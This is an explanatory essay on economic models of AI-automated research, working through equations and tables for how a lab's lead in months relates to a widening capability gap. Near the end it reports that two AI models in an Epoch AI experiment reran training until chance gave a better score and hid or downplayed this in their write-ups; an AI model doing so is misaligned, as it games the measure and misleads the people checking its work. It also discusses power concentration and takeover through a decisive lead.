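# Formal models of how AI-accelerated research turns a small lead between AI labs into a large one

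## Background: AI that does AI research, and how economists model research

AI companies now use their own models for much of the research that produces the next models. A small literature in economics and AI forecasting describes this loop with equations. Part of it is about competition between labs, and whether one lab's slight lead grows, shrinks or stays the same once its models take over the research.

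Suppose one lab, the follower, finishes a model in April that is as good as the one its rival, the leader, had in January. The leader is three months ahead. Both labs now use their best models as researchers. The leader's models are better at research, which speeds up its work, but the leader also faces harder problems, and the follower can learn from what the leader has already found. The lead in months is the time since the leader was where the follower is today. The capability gap is the difference between what the two labs' models can do on the same day. Once research speeds up, one of these measures can grow while the other shrinks.

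AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that these systems did with at most broad direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to the same figures. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the record of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, reports that labs also tend to use new models for their own research before releasing them, so the leading lab's best model for research may be one that nobody outside the lab can use.

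### What goes into AI progress

Research labour, the most familiar input, is the work of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AI systems do it. The other large input is computing power, or compute. Some of it runs experiments, some trains the final model, and a growing share runs the AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats each of these uses, as well as data, as a separate input, because a shortage of any one could hold back the rest. It cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that experiments took nearly all the rest.

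AI progress comes from hardware, meaning more or better chips, or from software, meaning anything that gets a better AI system out of the same chips. Software progress includes new model designs and training methods, better data, fine-tuning, and "scaffolding", the ordinary programs that let a model use tools or work through a long task. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives an example of each kind of progress in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). GPT-3 was basically GPT-2 with far more compute, while ChatGPT came from retraining GPT-3.5 to hold a conversation and giving it a simple interface.

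Most of the models track only software progress and hold the stock of chips fixed, because software improvements feed back into research fastest. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares how long different improvements take to do this. For software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, and methods that adjust an existing model take much less time. A better chip technology needs many months to reach the factories and build up a stock of chips, and new chip factories take years. If a lead of a few months is going to change quickly, the change will therefore come from software. Accelerating progress from software alone, with compute fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion.

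To put this into equations, we can define a lab's software level, S, as how much AI capability the lab gets from a fixed amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, S doubles. One measure Cunningham and colleagues use is the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2. By that measure, software improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

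Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by S. A lab with 100,000 chips and a software level of 4 has the same effective compute as a lab with 400,000 identical chips and a software level of 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Capability seems to rise by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, so it is often easier to work with s, the logarithm of S, which increases by the same amount each time S doubles.

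The measure assumes that a software improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, but this isn't true of some improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high compute and rather small ones at low compute. Two labs could therefore get quite different value from the same methods if they have different numbers of chips. Chan and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh doing old tasks more efficiently against becoming able to do new ones in a single number.

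### The research equation

Economists have long had an equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and the AI literature borrowed it. In words: technology improves faster when more researchers work on it, and more slowly the further it has already come, because people tend to find the easy ideas first. In symbols, with software as the technology:

g = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of the software level, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same form for technology in general. The model's results depend mostly on the two exponents.

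The first, λ (lambda), measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. λ is probably below 1, because large teams duplicate work and some steps have to wait for others.

The second, β (beta), measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, research never gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level halves the pace that the same staff can sustain.

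The equation goes back to Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), a founding paper of modern growth theory. Romer made the output of new designs proportional to the skilled labour in research and to the stock of existing designs, which amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0. He reasoned that an engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on a century of other people's solutions. With these settings, a research staff of constant size produces exponential growth without end. Romer admitted that this was "more like an assumption than a result", but he saw no evidence that opportunities for research were running out.

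The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the resources going into research had grown exponentially while productivity growth had stayed roughly level. Under Romer's version, growth should have soared. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of Romer's work after the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, describes the fix, which is to keep the equation and let β be greater than 0. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, then measured the effect industry by industry. In their best-known case, computer chips, doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips still improved quickly because the industry kept adding researchers.

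That last point follows from the equation. For g to hold steady, the gain from a growing workforce has to cancel the loss from harder problems, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times g. The steady rate of progress is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, which is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As long as the researchers are people, the workforce grows only as fast as labs can recruit, so recruitment sets the pace of progress.

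### What automation changes

Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at a lab. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. The first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Cunningham and colleagues' definition accounts for this by requiring AI to match human researchers for the same money. They add that a lab could have this ability and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

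Automation changes where L comes from but leaves the equation the same. Labs used to get research labour by hiring people, but with automation it depends on their own software. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to treat L as proportional to S. If better software only reduces the compute needed to run a model, then doubling S halves the compute each automated researcher needs, and the same chips can run twice as many. If better software instead makes models more capable, L is proportional to S only if a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and it could be wrong in either direction. For example, many mediocre researchers may never equal one brilliant one, in which case gains in capability are worth more than the assumption implies.

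Putting L = c·S into the research equation, with c a constant, gives:

g = k · c^λ · S^(λ−β)

The output of research now feeds back into its input. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of software rises as software improves, even with no new chips or staff. If β is larger, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. If the two are equal, software grows exponentially at a constant rate. These three cases correspond to r above 1, below 1 and equal to 1.

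In a toy example from Forethought, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If they take three and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, because the work grows by only half each time. Research gets harder in both cases, but it gets harder faster than the workforce grows only in the first. In the equation, λ is 1 in both cases, while β is about 1.6 in the first and about 0.6 in the second.

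This kind of acceleration is separate from the one-off jump when automation arrives. To roughly estimate this jump, Chan and colleagues divide the text that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day, around ten trillion tokens (word fragments), by the roughly half a million tokens a model produces on a task of up to eight hours. The result is about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand researchers a leading company employs. Even if β is larger than λ, such a jump could bring a period of very fast progress before the slowdown. But full automation does not by itself guarantee an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good supposed in 1965 that it would.

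The equation has several limitations, and how much they matter is disputed. Its simple form ignores the compute that experiments need, which does not automatically grow with the number of researchers. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite progress in finite time, which is physically impossible. λ may also change as the workforce grows, because a workforce a thousand times larger would presumably run out of easily divided tasks and be left with those it has to do in sequence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a version in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Forethought defends the standard form as better than the main alternatives, but lists it among the more likely sources of an error that would overturn the analysis.

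### From one economy to two rivals

Romer wrote the equation for a whole economy in which every researcher can draw on everything that anyone has discovered. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. An idea's owner may still be able to keep others from using it, and AI labs try to do this by guarding their training methods and sometimes their best models. If two labs shared everything, they would have a single software level, but if they kept every secret, each would follow its own equation, with its own S and, after automation, its own L. Real labs fall between these extremes, and much of the disagreement about leads is about how much knowledge spreads between labs.

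A large lead matters mostly for political reasons. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one project take complete control of the world. Chan and colleagues warn of a less extreme outcome, in which a state turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They argue that the checks companies, states and branches of government place on each other work only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. A software-driven acceleration would make this problem worse, because whoever owned the chips and the algorithms would hold the power. Toner and colleagues think such an acceleration could run inside a company for some time with few signs visible from outside.

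One broad expectation is that leads erode under these conditions, because the leader runs into harder problems first, its ideas leak or others rediscover them, and a follower with enough chips reaches the same level a little later. The other is that leads compound, because the better model does better research, which produces an even better model, until a three-month head start becomes a gap the follower cannot close.

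## Why a constant lead in months can be a growing gap in capability

In the simplest model, two AI labs follow the same research equation, own the same chips and learn nothing from each other, so a three-month lead stays a three-month lead. When research speeds up, each lab makes more progress in three months, so the capability gap widens even though the follower is still three months behind.

### One lab after full automation

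*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) works out the equation for a single lab that has just automated its research and gets no more chips. The equation has two inputs, AI research labour and compute for experiments. Compute is fixed, so it becomes part of the constant, but including it as an input reduces the effect of extra labour. The resulting exponent on labour, p, corresponds to λ here, and the paper's returns parameter, p/β, is the same r as before.

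If s is the natural logarithm of S, the growth rate g is just the speed at which s rises (a doubling adds about 0.69), and the equation becomes:

ds/dt = k · e^(c·s), where c = λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

The letter k now means the progress rate on the day of full automation, when S is set to 1, and it absorbs the constants of the earlier version. The letter c now means the strength of the feedback from better software to faster research, which is positive when r is above 1, zero when r is 1 and negative when r is below 1.

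In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(−c) times as long as the one before it. With λ at 1, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and about 35% more if r is 0.7.

After t months, the equation gives s = −(1/c)·ln(1 − ckt) and a progress rate of k/(1 − ckt). If c is positive, the rate approaches infinity as t approaches 1/(ck). If c is zero, the solution is instead the straight line s = kt.

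### Two labs on the same path

Davidson and Houlden's model has only one lab in it. The two-lab formulas below extend their equation and are not among their published results.

Suppose the follower fully automates its research τ months after the leader. On that day it has the software the leader had τ months earlier, so it can run the same number of automated researchers and has the same discoveries still to make. It therefore takes as long as the leader did to reach each new level, and stays τ months behind. If the leader stopped improving, the follower would catch up in exactly τ months.

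The same argument works for any growth law, exponential or not, in which a lab's rate of progress depends only on its own current level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes this as A′ = f(A), where A is some measure of capability and A′ is its rate of change, and finds the time from one level to another by adding up 1/f(A) over the levels in between. The time from the follower's level to the leader's is the lead in months. Each month, the leader's progress adds one month to this total and the follower's progress removes one, so the lead in months stays constant.

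The lead stays constant in months only if the growth law doesn't depend on the calendar date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same exponential form for a lab whose compute doubles every six months. A lab that starts a year late then has four times as much compute at each stage as it would have had on time. To follow the original path one year late, it has to cut the share of compute it gives to capability research from a half to an eighth. Gan calls this the replay identity, and uses it to show how a lab could pause for safety research and then resume the old schedule. If the late lab kept the share at a half, its delay would shrink. With Gan's numbers, it would fall from 12 months at the start to about five by the end of what would have been an 18-month path.

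Gan's model has no rival lab, but the same arithmetic applies to a follower whose compute grows in step with the leader's. The result that a lead stays constant in months therefore assumes fixed compute. The lead shortens if compute grows at both labs, and it can shorten or lengthen if their compute is unequal.

### How large the gap becomes

The capability gap G is the leader's s minus the follower's s. Since the follower is where the leader was τ months ago, G is simply the progress the leader has made in the last τ months. That is τ times the leader's average progress rate over those months, so as a rule of thumb:

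G ≈ τ · g

A constant lead multiplied by a rising rate gives a widening gap. If the rate is falling, the gap shrinks. For r above 1, the exact formula is:

G = (1/c) · ln[1 + ckτ/(1 − ckt)]

The clock t starts when the leader automates, and the formula holds once the follower has automated too, from t = τ. For r equal to 1 the gap is constant at G = kτ. For r below 1, it is easier to write b for −c, which is then positive:

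G = (1/b) · ln[1 + bkτ/(1 + bk(t − τ))]

In this last case the gap falls towards zero as t grows, even though the follower is still τ months behind.

The table shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's, which is e^G. It uses λ = 1, a three-month lead, and software that doubles every two months at the moment of automation, so k is about 0.35 a month.

| Months since the leader automated | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
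|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 15 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1,260 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The lead is three months in every cell. In the first column, the leader's software has improved about 1,200-fold by month 12, and the follower's about 80-fold. The follower reaches 1,200-fold in month 15, three months after the leader, but by then the leader's software has improved far more.

The figure of 1,260 is extremely sensitive to small changes in the inputs, because with these settings the equation reaches infinity at month 17.3, less than six weeks later. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a vertical asymptote as a sign that something the model leaves out must dominate before then. The obvious candidates are limits on how far software can improve and the time it takes to train a new model. The rule of thumb also fails near the asymptote, because the progress rate more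 than triples during the three-month lead.

The example also accelerates faster than it would under Davidson and Houlden's central estimates. Their median r is 1.2, as in the first column, but their median for p, which stands in for λ, is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If λ is 0.3 and everything else stays the same, the ratios at months 3, 12 and 16 are 2.9, 3.6 and 4.0. The gap still widens because r is above 1, and it would narrow if r were below 1. But with the lower λ, it widens slowly enough that an observer might have trouble telling it from a constant gap over the first year or so.

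The starting speed k matters at least as much in the early months. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes software progress eight times as fast (their median, in a range from 2 to 32). Before automation, a three-month lead is therefore a twofold lead in software. If the speedup came all at once and r were 1, the leader's software would double eight times in the three months before the follower automated, and its lead would grow to a factor of 256.

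Even with r at 0.7 and λ at 1, the factor would reach about 17 before falling to 1.8 by month 12. So a gap can become very wide for a while even when research has poor returns and no software intelligence explosion takes place. In that case, the leader is ahead because it went through the jump first, and its advantage lasts until the follower has also gone through it and the slowdown has had time to narrow the gap.

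### Better researchers against easier problems

If we add a second lab to Forethought's toy example, the growing research workforce favors the leader, which has better AI researchers, while the increasing difficulty of problems favors the follower, which has easier discoveries left.

In the research equation, a lab whose log software level is higher by G has better researchers, which raises the log of its progress rate by λG, but faces harder problems, which lowers it by βG. The leader is therefore faster when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. The size of the gap affects the difference in speed between the labs, but not which lab is faster.

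At month 12 in the r = 1.2 example, the leader's software is 15 times as good as the follower's, so its research workforce counts for 15 times as much. But its problems are only about nine times as hard, so it progresses 56% faster than the follower. In the r = 0.7 example, also at month 12, the leader's workforce counts for 1.5 times as much but its problems are 1.8 times as hard, so it progresses 16% more slowly.

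In that second case, the follower is faster than the leader every day but never catches up by even a day. It is faster only because it is at an earlier stage. When it gets to where the leader is now, it will face the same hard problems and move just as slowly. To shorten the lead in months, the follower would have to get through some stage more quickly than the leader did, for example because it had more chips or had learned something from the leader.

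The same holds with the signs reversed when r is above 1. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a version of this for national economies. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. The paper then models each country's output as Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is its starting output, t is time and k is a constant, so growth speeds up as output rises. By the time the larger economy has doubled, the smaller one has grown by only 7%, and the ratio has risen from 8 to 15.

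Both countries follow this curve, with the smaller one a fixed time behind the larger, just as the follower lab trails the leader, although Forethought describes the result only as a growing lead in output. It also stresses that the result assumes countries don't trade or copy each other's technology, and it finds copying the more convincing objection.

### The same labs on different scales

So far "widening" has meant that G, the difference in log software level, grows. A gap that narrows by this measure can still widen in absolute terms. In the r = 0.7 example, the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's falls from 2.4 at month 3 to 1.4 at month 16, but the leader's level minus the follower's rises from 1.4 to 4.8 over the same period.

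*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, contains an early verbal statement of the difference between a lead counted in ideas and a lead in clock time. Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that one project could keep a technological lead through several years of fast AI progress and end up able to take over the world. In the review, he withdrew a key step of that argument because it had confused the two kinds of lead.

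In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's surplus of ideas over the others grows while its lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, where the distance between them grows but the second is always three seconds behind. Discovery in proportion to existing ideas is exponential growth, the case of r equal to 1, so the gap widens when measured in number of ideas but stays constant on a log scale.

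If the lead is a constant τ months, the gap on any scale is the progress the leader has made on that scale in the last τ months. The gap therefore widens exactly when the leader's progress on that scale is speeding up. In this baseline model, saying that leads compound is the same as saying that AI progress is accelerating, and both claims depend on the choice of scale.

No scale is obviously the right one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even people who agreed on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence would still have to decide what number to give each rank. It gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo score, the usual measure of their strength. But an Elo score is the logarithm of another measure, the Bradley–Terry strength, which can be read as the number of lottery tickets each player holds in a draw to decide the winner.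 By that measure, the same programs have improved exponentially.

The size of a lead in log software level also depends on how software is measured. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI would. Converting capability gains into an equivalent number of copies requires assumptions they call speculative. They estimate that software in this sense doubles every three months, while training efficiency, a more familiar measure, doubles every six. A three-month lead is therefore a factor of 2 on the first measure and about 1.4 on the second.

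*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studies in general how the scale used to measure capability affects the gap between two developers. One is a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially, and the other has a fixed budget and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap eventually goes to zero, and "mighty" if it does not. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

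In their model, the gap between the two developers grows in months as well as in compute. The follower can therefore fall further behind in time even as the gap in scores on a 0-to-100 test shrinks toward zero. This result is stronger than what is needed for labs with a constant lead.

A small change in what is measured can determine whether the measure has a limit. The error rate on a fixed set of tasks cannot fall below zero, but the number of nines in a model's reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) has no upper limit and rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Under one well-known scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The task horizon also has no upper limit. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do it. Fogelson and colleagues plot one trend in task horizons from the evaluator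 METR in two ways. The gap in hours keeps growing, but the gap in success rates on tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours first opens and then closes.

In the r = 1 example, whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured. Suppose the software level equals the task horizon in hours, and the odds of success on a one-hour task rise in proportion to that level. At month 3, the follower has a one-hour horizon and a 50% success rate, while the leader has a 2.8-hour horizon and a 74% success rate. At month 16, the horizons are about 91 and 256 hours, and both success rates are about 99%. The difference in horizons has grown from under two hours to 165 hours, the difference in success rates has shrunk from 24 percentage points to less than one, and the ratio of the horizons has stayed at 2.8.

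The lead in months is the same on all of these scales, because rescaling changes the number attached to each capability level but not the date on which a lab reached it. This holds only while the scale still separates better models from worse ones. A test can't show a lead once both labs score 100% on it. Describing the lead with one number also assumes that capability can be ranked on a single scale. A lab that is six months ahead in writing code but even with its rival in biology has no single lead.

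### Which measure suits which question

Published comparisons often give the gap in both months and capability. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. By the rule of thumb, the frontier is moving at about two points a month. If that pace doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 16 points, and someone who looked only at the index might conclude that the trailing developers had become worse at keeping up. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that a capability index of this kind is roughly linear in the logarithm of compute, so it should behave more like G than like a test score.

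The log software level is the natural measure for predicting which lab will do faster research, because λ and β are defined on it. Two labs may differ greatly in research speed even if both score near the maximum on a benchmark.

Other questions are about when a model crosses a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues mention a model that can reliably help a user reproduce a software vulnerability, or guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses the threshold, how far the leader has passed it matters little. The lead in months is then the useful number, because it measures how long only the leader has the capability and others can still prepare for its spread.

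If the two labs' systems compete directly, for instance as attacker and defender in cyberspace, the ratio of their strengths is more informative. If strength were proportional to the software level, the leader would win 58% of the time with a ratio of 1.4, 74% with a ratio of 2.8, and about 94% with a ratio of 15. Some rewards, such as a contract for the best model, go entirely to whoever is ahead, so even a tiny lead is enough to win them. Fogelson and colleagues leave such cases out of their classification because the outcome depends on both developers' capabilities.

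The lead in months matters again when the leader wants to use better software to make something that takes longer to build. Forethought considers whether a company that automated AI research first could come to own more than half of the world's physical capital. In its example, the company acquires $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's stock would have to double every month. Forethought thinks capital is unlikely to grow that fast right after AI reaches human level, though it later raised the odds for a company that had already been through a software intelligence explosion. A wider capability gap could shorten the doubling time, but the number of doublings still depends on how many months the company has.

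It is unclear whether the lead needed for world domination is better measured in time or in ideas. Kokotajlo guesses that a 30-year technological lead was not enough during much of history, but was enough during and after the industrial revolution. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. This estimate measures the lead in time, but the required lead shrinks as progress accelerates, which comes close to requiring a fixed lead in ideas. When a commenter asked whether the lead in ideas was the better measure, Kokotajlo thought it might be, and suggested checking whether the number of years needed for domination had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year.

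## How research speed rises with the capability of a lab's models

The two-lab formulas treated full automation as a switch: one day a lab's people do the research, and the next day its models do. Real labs hand the work over piece by piece, and the research speedup (how many times faster research goes with AI than with human researchers alone) climbs as the models improve. If we write the speedup as a function of the software level, m(S), a lab's progress rate is:

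g = k · m(S) · S^(−β)

Here k is the rate the human staff would achieve alone when S is 1. After full automation, m(S) is proportional to S^λ, which reproduces the earlier equation. Before full automation, m(S) can be almost any increasing function of S.

The leader progresses faster than the follower when its greater speedup outweighs the extra difficulty of its problems. For a small gap, this requires a 1% rise in S to increase the speedup by more than β percent. After full automation, a 1% rise in S increases the speedup by λ percent, so the leader is faster only if r is above 1. During partial automation, the increase can be much larger or smaller than λ percent, so r does not determine which lab is faster.

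If the labs have equal chips and share no knowledge, the shape of this curve affects the capability gap between them but not the lead in months.

### The work that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which eight go on writing code and running experiments and two on deciding what to try. If AI does the eight weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, a speedup of 3.6. If AI does it instantly, the two weeks of deciding remain, and the speedup is 5. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a faster component could speed up a whole computer. If AI does a share a of the work x times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, the speedup is:

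1 / [(1 − a) + a/x]

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The ceiling in the last column depends only on the share of work left to people. Raising automation from 90% to 95% of the work doubles the ceiling, just as going from no automation to 50% does.

This is how a gap can widen during partial automation even if r later proves to be below 1. Take r = 0.7 and λ = 1, as in the earlier example, and suppose the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's. The leader's problems are then about 2.7 times as hard. If the follower has automated 80% of its research and the leader 95%, and AI does its part almost instantly, their speedups are 5 and 20. The leader has four times the speedup against 2.7 times the difficulty, so it progresses about 50%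 faster. Once both labs have automated everything, software that is twice as good gives only twice the speedup. The leader is then 26% slower than the follower, and the gap starts to close. A gap that widens while people still do part of the research is therefore weak evidence about r.

Researchers can often use more of whatever has become easier to get, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Amdahl's law leaves out this flexibility because it assumes that every project needs its ingredients in fixed proportions. Economists measure the flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as one kind of work can more easily replace another.

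### Cheaper AI labour and broader capability

In the standard research equation, enough mediocre researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

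If a lab has L human researchers and its AI systems supply the labour of X more, its research capacity R, also counted in researchers, cannot exceed either of two limits:

R ≤ min{ L + X, L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) }

L + X is the total supply of labour. The other term is the most the lab could produce with unlimited AI labour, which is limited because people still have to do the tasks that haven't been automated. When σ is 0, this limit is Amdahl's ceiling. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is much higher. A lab that has automated 80% of its tasks could produce up to 62 times the output of its human staff alone, compared with 5 times when σ is 0.

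Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 3,000 more, and AI can do 80% of the tasks. The model gives a capacity of 4,000. If AI becomes able to do 99% of the tasks and nothing else changes, capacity stays at 4,000 because the same labour is spread over more tasks. If AI can still do only 80% of the tasks but AI labour grows a thousandfold, capacity rises to about 57,000. The ceiling in that case is 62,000, so further increases in AI labour would add little.

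While research keeps getting harder, neither efficiency nor capability gains can sustain acceleration alone. The tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the number of automated researchers stays fixed if only capability does. A software intelligence explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling set by the human tasks.

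Tadepalli estimates both efficiency and capability from recent data. The efficiency estimate relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed to run a model has fallen for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. The capability estimate uses METR's task horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and 46% of that growth came from software. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

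With the central values, doubling cumulative research raises efficiency 2.1-fold, barely enough to meet the efficiency condition, and raises the human-task ceiling about 11-fold. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

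The capability estimate assumes that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. That is a strong assumption, since choosing a research direction may take an expert an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency. Tadepalli's formal model always assigns some tasks to people, so it cannot describe a lab after full automation.

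Tadepalli models a single lab, but the limits imply that if two labs are both short of AI labour, the leader gains little from having a model that can do more kinds of research. X is efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, so a follower with more chips could have higher research capacity even if its model is less capable.

### Can models judge and invent?

Research judgement, often called research taste, means choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. If people keep doing this part of the work, it limits how fast research can go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, but not at choosing problems.

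Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, they have the model under test only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding model and the same amount of computing time. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline. A model that matches the baseline's score in half the computing time has a compute multiplier of 2.

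The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and costs about a thirtieth of the experts' average per run. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the final score, regardless of how quickly a model reaches it, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

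At the earlier doubling time, a three-month lead made the leader's experiments about 16% more productive per hour of computing. At the recent one, it makes them twice as productive. Measured by final scores, the lead gives an advantage of about 15% in both periods. The twofold figure is relevant if a shortage of chips is holding up a lab's experiments, and the 15% figure if the lab needs better results than anyone has yet achieved.

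Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by how far they departed from published work. None contained a newly invented component, and the better runs mostly combined known methods. When they hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Frontier research seldom has a clear measure of success, so the multiplier inside a lab may well be lower.

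They also put the trend into two forecasting models. Both use the gain in taste per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, the multiplier now doubles every 4.6 points. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI takeoff, previously used a doubling about every 8 points. With 4.6, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

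The other model comes from Cunningham and colleagues' work on recursive self-improvement. In this model, software progress sustains itself only if research effort rises by about 15% per index point, but reported productivity gains imply a rise of only about 9%. Better taste adds to these gains by making experiments more productive. With this effect included, progress in a fully automated lab becomes self-sustaining for most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

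Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on the assumption that the trend on one-chip tasks carries over to the largest labs. The result for the AI Futures Model also depends on the assumption that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of the whole research process. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved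 no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and they hid or downplayed this in their write-ups. Two newer models still fell short of the paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

This result comes from one task, and Owen and Bye stress how fast models are improving. But it suggests that humans still do a substantial share of research, because the models did not come up with a good enough idea and someone had to check everything they reported. People still do this checking, and they have more of it to do when AI produces more results.

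### Faster coding and faster AI progress

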